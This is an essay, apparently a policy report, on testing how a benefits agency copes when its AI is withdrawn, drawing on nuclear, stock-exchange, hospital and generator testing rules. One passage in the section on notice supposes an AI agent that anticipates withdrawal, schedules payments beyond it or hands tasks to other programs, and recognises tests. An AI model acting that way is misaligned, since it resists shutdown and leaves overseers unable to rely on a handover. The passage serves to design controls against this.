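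Software testers use a similar method, called pairwise testing. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined reports of software failures and found that most required only one condition or two together, though a few required as many as six. This supports testing pairs before larger groups, but the proportions may be quite different for an office, because demands on staff add up, whereas a software condition, typically a setting or an input, either triggers the fault or doesn't. If replacing the AI takes 70 caseworkers per function, any two functions need 140 of the agency's 200 and all three need 210, so the agency could pass every test of two functions and still be short of staff when it loses all three.

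Withdrawing four functions at a time catches some of these cases, since the six withdrawals include 24 of the 56 possible groups of three. Only a full withdrawal includes all 56. The paired plan is therefore most useful between full withdrawals, or for an institution that can't risk one.

### The eight-year cycle for nuclear exercises

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear power plants to vary their emergency exercises. The current rule is in a copy on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US regulations and last checked this one for updates on 26 August 2026. Each plant must exercise its own emergency plan every two years. Every exercise must give staff the chance to show key skills in the control room and the other emergency centres, but the scenarios have to change. Within each eight-year cycle, they must include

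- an attack on the plant
- an event with no release of radioactive material, or one too small to require action to protect the public
- an emergency that begins in, or quickly reaches, one of the two most serious classes
- the use of the plant's strategies for coping with extensive damage
- cooperation between the plant's staff and outside responders.

An exercise every two years gives four in a cycle, so at least one has to include two of the five elements. The plant must record what each scenario contained. Between exercises it must also hold drills, at least one of which combines several areas of the response, such as assessing the accident and notifying the authorities. These drills can be less demanding than the exercises, because the plant needn't open all its emergency centres, instructors may help, and staff may work through problems without the controllers stepping in. The benefits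 agency could use similar drills to practise withdrawing two functions together before it does so during real work.

The rule also requires plants to choose scenarios that don't lead staff to respond out of habit, based on what earlier drills taught them to expect. The order of the scenarios is largely open, and according to NRC guidance on reviewing them, the regulations set no frequency for the attack exercise within the cycle. Like a shuffled list, however, the cycle becomes more predictable toward its end. If a plant has held three exercises without an attack, its staff can be fairly sure that the fourth will include one.

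The framework may soon become optional for more plants. On 1 July, the NRC (2026) announced a proposal to make performance-based emergency planning available to every type of reactor. The full text, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, leaves the eight-year cycle unchanged for plants that stay with the present rules. Comments were due by 31 August (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). A timeline by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) still listed the rule as a proposal on 1 September.

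The cycle is a useful model of how to guarantee coverage while varying the content, although the requirement alone doesn't show that plants respond better because of it. Eight years would be too long for the benefits agency. With four updates a year, its AI would change 32 times in that period, and a fallback that worked at the start might be useless long before its next test.

### Functions that belong in every cycle

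By testing one function a quarter, the agency can test all eight every two years. If it later delegates thirty, a full rotation will take seven and a half years, and it will have to decide which functions can wait.

The square-root formula gives a threshold. Suppose a test of one function costs €40,000, its fallback develops a hidden fault once in 16 years (an eighth of the overall rate), and the agency really needs that fallback once in five years. A test every two years is then worthwhile if a broken fallback would cost at least

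2 × €40,000 ÷ (1/16 × 0.2 × 2²) = €1.6 million

If a failure in letter-writing would cost €500,000, the best interval between withdrawals is about three and a half years, so letter-writing can skip every other cycle. Eligibility should be withdrawn several times in each cycle if a failure there would cost €20 million, because the best interval is then about seven months.

The loss should include any harm to other functions. Even a seemingly minor function like rostering belongs in every cycle if the other fallbacks need its staff list to call people in. In its proposal, the NRC uses similar reasoning to decide which parts of an emergency plan are "risk-significant". It lists the most essential tasks, such as classifying the emergency and notifying the authorities, and adds staffing and facilities because those tasks depend on them. The NRC wrote this definition for changes to emergency plans,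 not for choosing exercises, but it would be a sensible starting point for an agency's own list.

Payments also belong in every cycle, but managers will want to exempt them because claimants can't wait for their money. The agency can make the test safer by withdrawing payment scheduling for only a small group of claimants, with staff ready to pay them by hand. If even this limited test seems too dangerous, the agency has good reason to doubt that its fallback works.

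Appeal summaries can usually wait, but they should still be withdrawn occasionally, because other staff may have begun to rely on them since the last test. A function that is never withdrawn is in effect exempt, and carries the same risk as the exempt list for Google's servers.

### Rotating people, shifts and offices

Withdrawing the AI from eligibility decisions in one office shows only how that office copes. If the agency always tests the office whose manager volunteers, and caseworkers there decide nine claims a day without the AI while the average across the agency is seven, the agency will expect to decide 1,800 claims in an emergency but will decide only 1,400. Choosing offices from a shuffled list avoids this. Within an office, the agency should choose caseworkers at random instead of asking for the best ones, and make sure that some of those chosen joined after the AI was introduced.

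Shifts and weekdays matter because a fallback may depend on one person. Suppose only one employee knows how to start the old rules-based program, and she works three days a week, including Tuesdays. If every test falls on a Tuesday, the agency will never find out that the fallback depends on her. If it tests on three different weekdays chosen at random, there is only a 10 percent chance that she will be at work for all three. A quicker method is to send the most experienced person home for the morning and see whether anyone else can do the job.

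US states with more than one nuclear plant face a similar problem, because the same state officials may have to work with different plants and local authorities. Under the rule posted on CustomsMobile, these states should rotate full participation in attack exercises from site to site. A state or local authority with a role at several sites must take full part in one exercise every two years and at least a limited part in the others. The benefits agency could do the same with its head office. Managers there would join a full rehearsal with one regional office, and would only answer calls and make decisions in the rest.

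Using several offices at once also speeds up the rotation of functions. In the formula for partial tests, T₁ is the time between tests that can reach the same fault. If the agency withdraws one of its eight functions each quarter, it tests payments only every two years. T₁ for a fault in payments is then two years instead of three months, and partial tests are worth much less than in the earlier calculation. But if four offices each lose a different function on the same morning once a quarter, the agency can cover all eight functions in two quarters, and T₁ falls to six months.

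Testing all 80 combinations of eight functions and ten offices would take five years at four a quarter, but the agency can test every function and every office at least once in three quarters. That is enough to learn something useful, because a missing set of instructions will probably show up wherever the agency tests that function, and an office with too few trained people will probably struggle with several functions. The remaining combinations matter mainly for work that differs between offices, such as claims with foreign income in an office near a border. Functions that the head office runs for everyone, such as payments, have no regional version to test, so the agency should rotate the staff and shifts that run them.

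## Announced and unannounced withdrawals

Caseworkers who know the date of a withdrawal can prepare for it. They may look up procedures they have forgotten, and their manager may ask the most experienced people to postpone their holidays. The agency then learns how well a prepared office copes, but the office would probably be unprepared for a court order or a supplier's failure. Notice is still useful, because preparing is a form of training and some people need time to avoid harm. The agency should therefore decide separately how much notice to give managers, the staff who take over, claimants, suppliers and the AI.

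### What each group can do with a warning

Managers can distort the result most. Suppose 3,000 claims are normally waiting for a decision. If managers learn of the withdrawal five working days ahead, they can use the AI's spare capacity to decide 500 more claims a day than arrive, which cuts the queue to 500. Four days without the AI then add 2,400 claims, which leaves the queue slightly shorter than usual. Managers can also borrow former caseworkers from other departments. If 40 of them each decide seven claims a day, the office decides 1,680 claims a day and falls behind by 320 instead of 600. The agency should record both the queue and the number of claims each regular caseworker decides, because the second is harder to inflate.

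A day's notice lets the staff who take over prepare, for example by reading the instructions and checking that their passwords still work. But it also lets them collect the AI's advice in advance. Before a Tuesday withdrawal, a caseworker might ask the AI on Monday evening for recommendations on every claim she expects to decide the next day, then follow them while the agency records her work as unaided. If staff know the date of a withdrawal, the agency should give them only claims that arrived that morning.

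Claimants who hear of a withdrawal can apply early or put off a phone call. This protects them, but it also reduces the day's workload. If one in five of the day's applicants waited until the next day, 1,600 claims would arrive and the shortfall would be 200. A public warning would also reach the agency's staff, who can read its website. The agency could announce in January that it will work without AI on two days that year, and tell claimants on the morning of each which decisions will be late.

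With a warning, the AI's supplier can postpone any update due that day and keep engineers ready to restore the service. It also needs to know that the agency cut the connection on purpose, or its support team may try to reconnect the AI. But a company that provides a backup model shouldn't know the date if the agency is testing whether the company can handle 2,000 extra claims at short notice.

The AI may learn of the withdrawal even if nobody tells it. It draws up the agency's staff roster, so 40 extra caseworkers on Tuesday would be a clue. An AI agent that expects a withdrawal could schedule payments beyond it or pass tasks to other programs, perhaps only to get its work done. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that some models can also recognise a test. An orderly handover in a planned withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that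 the AI would hand over in the same way if the agency meant to remove it for good. The agency should rely on controls outside the AI, such as a payment system that refuses its credentials. The withdrawal gives more reliable evidence about people, because a caseworker's speed without the AI doesn't depend on whether the AI recognised the test.

### India's rules for stock exchanges

India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), requires both announced and unannounced tests. Its rules apply to stock exchanges, the clearing corporations that settle trades, and the depositories that hold investors' securities electronically. Each must keep a backup site, preferably in a different earthquake zone from the main one and otherwise at least 500 kilometres away. The rules are in *Trading Software and Technology*, a chapter of SEBI's December 2024 master circular.

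| Test | Frequency | Notice | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | Every quarter | "Minimal" for backup staff at exchanges and clearing corporations | All operations run from the backup site for at least one full trading day |
| Live session | Two consecutive days every six months | No limit stated | Real trading on normal working days |
| Unannounced live session | At least one day every six months | 45 minutes | Real trading from the backup site |

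The drill mainly tests the people at the backup site, because SEBI forbids staff at the main site to help them in any way. If they were allowed to help, an expert could solve each problem by phone, and nobody would find out whether the backup staff could solve it themselves. The benefits agency could apply the same rule to the technicians who run its AI.

The two-day session adds real trading and keeps the exchange on its backup site overnight. SEBI has traced some past failures to mistakes in the routines that close one trading day and open the next. An exchange that returned to its main site after one day would not test opening a second day from the backup.

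The unannounced session takes away the time to prepare. SEBI explained in an earlier version of the rule, which called for two unannounced days, that surprise would help show the state of processes "that may not get tested in a planned exercise". The present notice of 45 minutes matches the time an exchange has to restore operations in a real disaster, which it must declare within 30 minutes of a critical system failing. The agency could choose its notice in the same way. If its emergency plan states that caseworkers can take over within two hours, they should get two hours' notice.

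SEBI shortened its notice of unannounced sessions after a real failure. On 24 February 2021, a fault at the National Stock Exchange halted trading for nearly four hours, according to Money9's *Sebi asks exchanges to restart operations within 45 minutes of technical glitch*. Moneylife's *SEBI TAC Questions Failure of NSE Management in Shifting Operations* reports that the regulator's technical advisers questioned the managers' failure to move trading to the backup site. The advisers decided that SEBI would give four hours' notice from April 2021 and 45 minutes' notice from July.

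The exchange already had a scheme for unannounced live sessions, which goes back to a circular of June 2020, according to its notices. Practising the move evidently didn't ensure that anyone would order it. A scheduled withdrawal happens on a date set in advance, so even one that comes as a complete surprise doesn't test the decision to withdraw the AI. The agency should practise that decision separately, for example by showing a duty manager a realistic series of error reports and recording when she would withdraw the AI.

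Unannounced sessions can also become predictable. On Thursday 5 March 2026, the National Stock Exchange of India's *Live trading session from Disaster Recovery (DR) site* (2026) announced to members that trading would run from the backup site that day and the next. The exchange issued a nearly identical notice on Thursday 3 September, exactly 26 weeks later. Two dates don't prove a pattern, but anyone who expected another session six months after the March one would have been ready. Both notices refer to the scheme for unannounced sessions, yet each covers two consecutive days. The exchange may therefore be using one session to meet both of SEBI's live-trading requirements, in which case only the first day is a surprise.

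The notices suggest that a lack of warning causes the exchange's members little trouble. Members didn't have to change their connection settings, although traders with computers in the exchange's own data centre were told to expect different delays. SEBI asks exchanges and the other institutions to design their systems so that members needn't reconfigure anything. The benefits agency could do the same for claimants by keeping the same form and telephone number whether or not the AI is on.

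An unannounced session that starts when trading opens does not test a switch in the middle of the day, which is the hardest time to make one. SEBI covers this by requiring mock trading to include a move to the backup site during the session. If the benefits agency withdrew the AI at eleven, hundreds of claims might be half finished, and staff would have to find out which documents the AI had already checked. A withdrawal at nine, before work begins, would not test this. The agency could start half of its withdrawals at a random hour.

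SEBI also recognises that switching sites doesn't help against a serious software fault, because both sites run the same software. It therefore requires clearing corporations to be able to run their risk checks on software from another clearing corporation, and to practise doing so at least once a quarter. A benefits agency whose only fallback is a second copy of the same AI has the same weakness, and even an unannounced test won't reveal it unless the test also excludes the copy.

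In 2026, SEBI's *Consultation Paper on Draft Circular for Trading Software and Technology* proposed dropping the quarterly drill in any quarter with a two-day live session, as the exchanges had asked. That would leave two drills a year instead of four. The paper lists no change to the unannounced day. Cutting drills first seems sensible, since a live session covers most of what a drill does, but neither can replace an unannounced day. SEBI's rules set out only what exchanges must do, so it is hard to tell from them how much faster an exchange recovers as a result.

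### When surprise makes people prepare

Economists have studied when inspectors should announce their visits. A small model shows the main trade-off. Suppose one team at the agency keeps the fallback ready by updating staff lists, accounts and instructions. This costs the team €500 a day, and the fallback is ready only on days when the team does this work. If the fallback isn't ready during a withdrawal, the team loses F from its budget. The agency averages one withdrawal every 60 working days, about one a quarter.

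If the team knows the date of a withdrawal, it prepares only for that day. If there is a 1 in 60 chance of a withdrawal each day, neglecting the fallback costs the team an average of F/60 a day, so it prepares every day if F is more than €30,000 and never if F is less.

The agency could also pick one day at random from each 60-day period. If r days remain and the withdrawal hasn't happened yet, the chance of it happening today is 1/r. The team therefore starts to prepare when F/r reaches €500. If F is €20,000, this happens when 40 days remain, so the team neglects the fallback for the first 20 days. Once the withdrawal is over, the team stops preparing until the next period.

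| Timing of the withdrawal | Days ready out of 60 if F is €20,000 | Days ready out of 60 if F is €40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced day | 1 | 1 |
| One unknown day in each 60 | 14 on average | About 30 on average |
| A 1 in 60 chance every day | 0 | 60 |

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses speeding to explain the difference between the top and bottom rows. If there are few police and fines are low, drivers who don't know where the police are will speed everywhere. Announcing the locations at least makes them slow down there. If there are many police or fines are high, secrecy makes drivers slow down on every road. Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. Students who find learning hard learn more if they know what the exam will cover, while those who learn easily should not be told, so that they study everything.

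An agency that barely reacts to a failed withdrawal should therefore announce the date. Announcing also works better than the table suggests, because some preparation lasts. A corrected staff list, for example, is still mostly correct a month later.

In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (2020), Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz distinguish between inspecting a firm to learn the quality of its work and inspecting it to make it work harder. In their model, quality changes only at random moments. The firm's effort at such a moment makes a good outcome more likely, but its past effort doesn't help. The firm cares about its reputation, and the inspector can commit to an inspection plan in advance.

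Regular inspections are best when the main goal is to gain information, because a random schedule leaves some long gaps. When the main goal is to get a firm to work hard, inspections should be random, with a constant chance of one occurring, because a firm that has just passed a periodic inspection has little reason to make an effort for a while. Some cases call for a mixture of the two.

*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) considers a worker on a long project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. Inspections are costly, and the worker loses the job if one finds that he has been shirking. Predictable inspections are better if work mainly brings the breakthrough sooner, and random ones if it mainly prevents a breakdown.

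This distinction suggests that the agency should change its timing as the fallback matures. While a team is writing the first instructions for manual payments and training people to use them, it is working towards completion and should have a fixed date. Once the fallback exists, the team has to keep it from decaying, and an unknown date becomes more useful. The comparison is loose, because a fallback has no single breakthrough and the agency probably won't dismiss anyone over a neglected staff list.

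All three theories assume that people can affect the result and respond to the chance of an inspection. Surprise doesn't help with faults that nobody could have prevented, such as a supplier's update that makes the AI's notes unreadable, and regular tests are better for finding those. The agency therefore needs to test at regular intervals to find faults, and to keep the day somewhat uncertain to discourage neglect.

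Random timing can also leave long gaps between withdrawals, a drawback the table omits. If each working day has a 1 in 60 chance of a withdrawal, there is a 36 percent chance that 60 working days pass without one and a 13 percent chance that 120 do. An agency that chose this method would also need to set a maximum gap.

### Evidence from hospitals

The best-known evidence on surprise comes from the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals. Its inspectors arrive unannounced and observe staff at work for several days. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, studied 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. They compared Medicare patients who entered hospital during an inspection week with those who entered in the three weeks before or after it. (Medicare is the public insurance scheme for older and some disabled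 Americans.)

Of about 245,000 patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of about 1.46 million admitted in other weeks. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the difference was 0.12 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 0.01 to 0.22). If the inspections caused this difference, they prevented roughly 290 deaths among patients admitted during inspection weeks. At major teaching hospitals, the death rate was 5.93 percent in inspection weeks and 6.41 percent in other weeks, an adjusted difference of 0.38 points.

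Because the hospitals didn't choose the week, the inspections are a plausible cause. Some uncertainty remains because the confidence interval nearly reaches zero and several other measures of patient safety didn't change significantly. Barnett and colleagues also didn't compare unannounced inspections with announced ones, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from surprise.

The improvement disappeared after the inspectors left, so surprise tests may not show how people normally perform. Staff had no time to prepare, but they knew that inspectors were watching and seem to have taken more care. Caseworkers may likewise concentrate harder on a withdrawal day than they would in the third week of an emergency. The agency can check this by comparing their error rate that day with their error rate on the claims they decide unaided throughout the year.

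Ehlers and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, randomly assigned 23 Danish hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections using the same 113 indicators. The unannounced inspections did not find significantly more problems. This is better evidence about the effect of notice than the American study, but the sample was small, and hospitals may not be able to correct many of their problems before an announced inspection. Surprise is likely to matter more for things managers can change within days, such as the number of staff on duty or the length of a queue.

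Hospitals also rehearse losing their electronic health records, which resembles a withdrawal more closely than an inspection does. The US government's guide *SAFER: Contingency Planning* (2016) recommends unannounced "downtime drills" at least once a year, so that staff practise ordering and recording treatment without the usual system. This is expert advice rather than a measured result, but it shows that patient-safety specialists accept some surprise even where mistakes can kill, provided that paper forms and trained staff are already in place.

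### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, customers of the AI company Anthropic lost access to two models with almost no warning. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the company received a US export-control order that barred every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that, to comply, it had to disable both models for all customers. The models had launched three days earlier, according to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

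The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reports that the company called the order a misunderstanding but said it would comply. Whoever was right, a customer could not have predicted the shutdown from the quality of the models' work.

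The suspension lasted almost three weeks, so a customer's plan for one day without the models would have been inadequate. On 1 July, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the Commerce Department had given permission and that both models were expected to return.

Little is known about how customers coped. Neither Anthropic's statement nor the news reports give figures for how many customers changed models or how long this took, or describe what stopped working. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the obvious fallback was whichever model a customer had used the week before. According to *US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access To Fable 5*, Fable 5's safeguards already used a similar fallback, automatically sending high-risk requests, such as those about cybersecurity, to less capable models.

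The timing probably made the loss easier to bear, because few institutions can hand over an important function to a new model in three days, let alone forget how to work without it. If the same order had removed a model that the benefits agency had used for two years, the caseworkers would have been out of practice and other programs might have depended on its output. The suspension is therefore good evidence that a model can be withdrawn without notice, but very weak evidence that institutions can cope with the loss.

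The order also helps in judging whether 45 minutes' notice is unrealistically short. It reached Anthropic on a Friday at 11:21 p.m. Central European time. If the benefits agency were in central Europe and had used one of these models, it would have had almost 58 hours before its offices opened on Monday, but less than seven before a payment run at six on Saturday morning. If the order had come on a Tuesday, the agency would have had less than ten hours, all overnight, before its offices opened. The federal agencies that used Claude in their regular work had up to six months to remove it after the president's order in February. Since real withdrawals can come with anything from no notice to half a year, the agency has good reason to practise with more than one notice period.

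### A known window and an unknown day

The main objections to unannounced withdrawals are that they harm claimants, who couldn't prepare for the test, and that staff may feel tricked. The harm to claimants depends on the function. A surprise day without AI delays some eligibility decisions by a day or two. A warning wouldn't shorten that delay, and caseworkers can decide the most urgent claims first. Payments can't wait, so the agency should warn anyone whose payment might be late, or have staff ready to pay them by hand, even though this makes that part of the test less of a surprise.

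Staff trust is harder to protect. If the AI is withdrawn without notice at nine, a caseworker who has to collect her child at four can't stay until seven to finish the extra work. If the fallback works only when people cancel their evenings, the agency should record that as a finding and let the backlog grow instead of ordering overtime. Managers shouldn't use the results against individuals, because people who fear punishment will hide the mistakes the agency wanted to learn about.

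This seems to conflict with the model above, in which surprise works only if someone has something to lose by failing. The answer is to hold the manager who maintains the fallback responsible, because she can update the staff list and arrange training, while the caseworkers who happen to be on duty can't.

Only the timing should be a surprise. When the exchange in Mumbai moves to its backup site, it tells its members that the session is planned and when normal service will resume. The agency should do the same in its message. If staff believed that the AI had really failed, the test would be slightly more realistic, but somebody might call the police or a newspaper.

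A reasonable compromise is to announce a window and keep the day secret. The Joint Commission's inspections work roughly like this, since hospitals know the next one will come within a few years of the last. At the benefits agency, staff would know that a full withdrawal will happen between, say, early March and the end of May. They could agree in advance on what it may require of them and would have no reason to feel that management had deceived them.

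The window has to be long enough to make special preparations expensive. Suppose a manager wants those 40 borrowed caseworkers, who cost €200 each per day, on duty when the withdrawal happens. If she knows the date, she pays €8,000. If she doesn't, she has to keep them from the start of the window until the withdrawal, which costs on average €84,000 for a window of 20 working days and €244,000 for one of 60. Few managers could hide sums like these in a budget. Useful preparation, such as correcting the staff list, costs about the same however long the window is.

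Like the shuffled list of functions, a window becomes predictable near its end. If the withdrawal comes early, the teams can also relax for the rest of the period. To discourage this, the agency could keep a one in four chance of another, smaller withdrawal before the window closes. It may also need to exclude a few days, such as the busiest payment day of the month. But emergencies can happen on those days too, so it should occasionally hold a withdrawal on one of them, with full notice.

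Notice for a surprise withdrawal could then look like this.

| Group | What they know in advance |
|---|---|
| Director, legal adviser and the technician who removes the AI's access | The exact day |
| Other managers | The window, then 45 minutes' notice |
| Caseworkers | The window, then 45 minutes' notice |
| Claimants | A general announcement in January, then a message on the day |
| One contact at the AI's supplier | The exact day |
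| Supplier of the backup model | The window |
| The AI system | Nothing, as far as the agency can manage |

A few people need to know the date so that they can prepare the return of the AI's authority and apply the stop rules. Someone outside the teams should draw the date, as SEBI does when it gives the exchanges their notice. The AI shouldn't have access to the calendar or messages that contain the date.

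The date of an unannounced withdrawal can leak, so the agency should check afterwards whether anyone prepared for it. It can compare the size of the queue and the numbers of staff on duty and holiday requests with those of the previous few weeks. If the queue shrank by 2,500 claims in the five days before the withdrawal, somebody probably knew the date.

An agency that runs two full withdrawals a year could announce one and keep the date of the other secret. The announced one gives people a fair chance to learn the fallback and shows whether it can work under good conditions. If it can't, the agency should repair the fallback before trying a surprise withdrawal. An office that fails with a month's notice will almost certainly fail with 45 minutes' notice, and claimants would suffer for a result the agency already knows.

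## How long a withdrawal must last

When the AI is switched off, some problems appear within an hour, such as an expired password or an empty worklist. Others build slowly and can take weeks to appear, whether or not the withdrawal was a surprise. Of these slower problems, a backlog is the easiest to calculate.

### The growing queue

Without the AI, the agency receives 2,000 claims a day and decides 1,400, so after t working days it has 600t undecided claims. If caseworkers take claims in order of arrival, a claim that arrives on day t waits

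600t/1,400 ≈ 0.43t working days

At the end of a two-day test, the wait is still less than one day. It reaches the legal limit of 15 days for claims that arrive on day 35.

The claims from day 35 come up for decision on day 50, so no decision is late until then. If the AI returned on day 50, its extra capacity would let the agency meet every remaining deadline too. The agency should therefore measure the queue instead of counting only late decisions. Otherwise it could go ten weeks without AI and conclude that nothing was wrong, even though it had 30,000 undecided claims and needed another twelve weeks to clear them.

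The wait reaches the limit sooner if conditions are worse at the start. If 3,000 claims are already waiting when the AI goes off, it reaches the limit on day 30. If tired staff manage only 1,200 claims a day, the agency falls behind by 800 claims a day. The wait then grows by two-thirds of a day each day and reaches the limit on about day 23.

### Projecting from a short test

The agency doesn't have to run for 35 days to learn that its limit is day 35. If c is the number of claims its caseworkers decide each day, claims reach the limit on day

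15c/(2,000 − c)

This works if c stays the same, but small errors in c change the result a lot because it depends on the gap between c and 2,000. At 1,300 claims a day the limit is day 28, and at 1,500 it is day 45. If output typically varies by about 100 claims from day to day, a two-day average can easily be off by 140 claims in either direction, which puts the limit anywhere between day 25 and day 50. Measuring for ten days narrows the range to between day 30 and day 41.

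The projection is wrong if output changes after the test ends. Suppose caseworkers decide 1,400 claims a day for two weeks, then tire and decide 1,200. A projection from the first ten days puts the limit at day 35, but they reach it on day 25. A short test can also put the limit too early. If people who are out of practice decide 1,000 claims a day in the first week and 1,400 after that, a two-day test puts the limit at day 15, but they reach it on about day 32.

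The backlog can itself reduce output. Suppose each day one in twenty of the people waiting asks to speak to a caseworker, and each conversation takes ten minutes. After two days, 1,200 claims are waiting and the conversations take ten hours, so the agency loses ten decisions out of 1,400, too few for anyone to notice in a test. By the end of the fourth week the loss is just over 100 decisions a day and still growing, so the agency reaches the limit on about day 27 instead of day 35.

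### Gaps that a queue doesn't show

Other gaps grow at their own pace, and the agency can test some of them without waiting.

| Gap | Shortest useful withdrawal | Quicker alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | Until daily output is steady | Calculate the rest |
| Tired staff | Until output, errors and overtime are steady | None |
| Stale data | The longest interval between updates | Give staff an old copy |
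| Missed month-end tasks | One whole month | Withdraw the AI for the last few days of a month |
| Exhausted supplies | Stock divided by daily use | Count the stock and check how fast more can arrive |
| Postponed work | Until the postponed work is due | Count what is unfinished |

There is no quick way to test for tiredness, because people often work harder at first. If each caseworker stays an extra hour and decides eight claims instead of seven, the office decides 1,600 a day and the projected limit is day 60. Few people could keep that up for twelve weeks. The overtime budget might run out first, since 200 extra hours a day at €40 each would use up €100,000 in less than three weeks.

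The effect of stale data is easier to test. Suppose the old rules-based program uses a table of typical rents that the AI updates every week. The table is correct on the first day of a withdrawal and four updates behind after a month. The agency can run the program with last month's table and see within a morning how the decisions change.

Testing a month-end task can require withdrawing the AI for the whole month. Suppose that on the last working day of each month the AI sends the finance ministry a list of every payment it has corrected. A two-day withdrawal on a random date has about a one in ten chance of including that day. If the agency withdraws the AI on that day alone, it learns whether staff can compile the list, but the AI will already have recorded the month's earlier corrections. The agency has to withdraw the AI for the whole month to learn whether staff would remember to record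 corrections themselves. India's stock exchanges cover a shorter cycle in the same way when they trade from their backup sites for two days in a row.

People may also postpone difficult work until the AI returns. Suppose one claim in ten takes three hours and the rest take about 47 minutes, so the average is still an hour. A caseworker who sets the hard claims aside can decide nine a day instead of seven. The office then decides 1,800 claims a day, exactly the number of easy ones that arrive, and seems to be doing well. But 200 hard claims a day go untouched, and the first of them are due after 15 working days. If the withdrawal ended in the second week, the agency would miss the problem unless it checked the age and difficulty of open claims.

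Some direct evidence of this behaviour comes from *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users of AI chatbots in South Korea to work without them for four consecutive working days and keep a diary. Some put tasks off or gave them up, and one said afterwards that she should start on the postponed tasks now that the study was over. Participants also accepted lower standards in their reading and writing. They often underestimated how long tasks would take, and at least one adjusted her schedule or worked overtime. One student said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week.

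Six of the ten were students, none was a caseworker, and all had volunteered, so the study can't show how common postponement would be at an agency. But it suggests that staff who know the AI will be back on Friday have a reason to leave the hardest work until then. The agency could tell them the latest date the AI could return instead of the exact date. It should also count postponed work as undone when it calculates output.

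### Generators, isolated networks and the 72-hour proposal

US hospitals combine many short tests of their emergency generators with an occasional long one. SSR's *Revisiting the Three-Year Four-Hour EPSS Load Test Requirements from NFPA 110-2010* quotes the federal rule, which draws on NFPA 110, a standard for emergency power. Hospitals must run each generator under load for 30 minutes twelve times a year, and for four continuous hours once every 36 months. The short runs total 18 hours over three years, but each ends too soon to reveal a problem that appears only in the second hour.

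According to Sunbelt Solomon's *NFPA 110 Compliance*, longer generator runs check the fuel supply, cooling, lubrication and the stability of the controls. The company sells power equipment and services, so it has an interest in recommending tests, but the reasoning is sound. A cooling system that removes heat slightly too slowly may work for half an hour and fail after two hours.

A generator test is also useful only under enough load. The monthly runs must normally reach at least 30 percent of a diesel generator's rated load. If they don't, the Joint Commission requires a yearly 90-minute test, with half an hour at 50 percent or more and an hour at 75 percent or more. The Kansas State Fire Marshal's *Fire Fact 082 Generator Testing* gives carbon build-up in diesel systems as the reason. The benefits agency would also be testing under too little load if it held its long withdrawal in a quiet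 month. If only 1,300 claims a day arrived in August, no backlog would form however long the AI stayed off.

Hospitals can combine the yearly test with the four-hour one, according to Health Facilities Management's *Complying with inspection, testing and maintenance for electrical systems*. The agency could likewise let a long withdrawal replace the short one due that quarter.

Even four hours is much less than a generator may have to run. The guide Uptime Compliance describes hospital systems that must provide power for 96 hours on stored fuel. Running a generator for four days to see whether the fuel lasts would be wasteful, since staff can measure how much is in the tank. Fuel can also go bad, and Electrical Trader's *Emergency Generator Testing* attributes a generator failure during Hurricane Irma to contaminated fuel. The standard requires a yearly check of fuel quality, which can be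 done without a long run.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, advises operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for much longer. Its *CI Fortify* (2025) advises them to develop the ability to isolate vital control systems from the internet and all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. The directorate warns that people will probably have to do by hand the work of any automated processes that crossed the boundary between the isolated systems and other networks, and that staffing levels may limit how far an operator can isolate its systems.

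The directorate's later advice, *CI Fortify* (2026), written with partner agencies, lists several problems that grow during isolation. Systems miss security updates, and operators see less of what is happening outside. Staff have to carry data in on portable drives, and the machines that scan those drives for malicious code may also miss updates, so a defence that isolation depends on can weaken over time. In a crisis, operators would also compete for fuel, chemicals and outside engineers, so an operator that could easily restock during its own test might be unable to do so then.

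The advice recommends periodic tests of isolation but doesn't say how long they should last or why the target is three months. Still, a long target is useful even if no test lasts that long, because the agency has to calculate how its backlog would grow over the whole period. Three months is about 63 working days. With caseworkers alone, the agency would have 37,800 undecided claims by then, and a new claim would wait 27 days. With the old rules-based program as well, it would fall behind by only 80 claims a day, and the wait after three months would be less than three days. Both fallbacks look adequate in a two-day test, but only the one that includes the rules-based program would last three months.

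The proposal that an institution should prove it can run for 72 hours without AI falls between these examples. It gives no data or calculation to support 72 hours. The figure is plausible for a chemical plant, the proposal's main example, because if four crews took turns working twelve-hour shifts, each crew would run the plant without AI at least once within three days. The proposal also suggests measuring how long operators take to stabilise a unit by hand, with 30 minutes as a possible target. A plant could measure this on the first day.

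Measuring a withdrawal in hours works poorly for an office, because the number of working days in 72 hours depends on when the withdrawal starts. If it starts on a Friday evening, it includes only one working day. If it starts on a Monday morning, it includes three, after which the agency is 1,800 claims behind and a new claim waits 1.3 days. The author also mentions a field test in which an AI controlled part of a chemical plant for 35 days. If a company needs five weeks to trust an AI to control a unit, it should be cautious about trusting people to run that unit after a three-day test.

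### Italian programmers without ChatGPT

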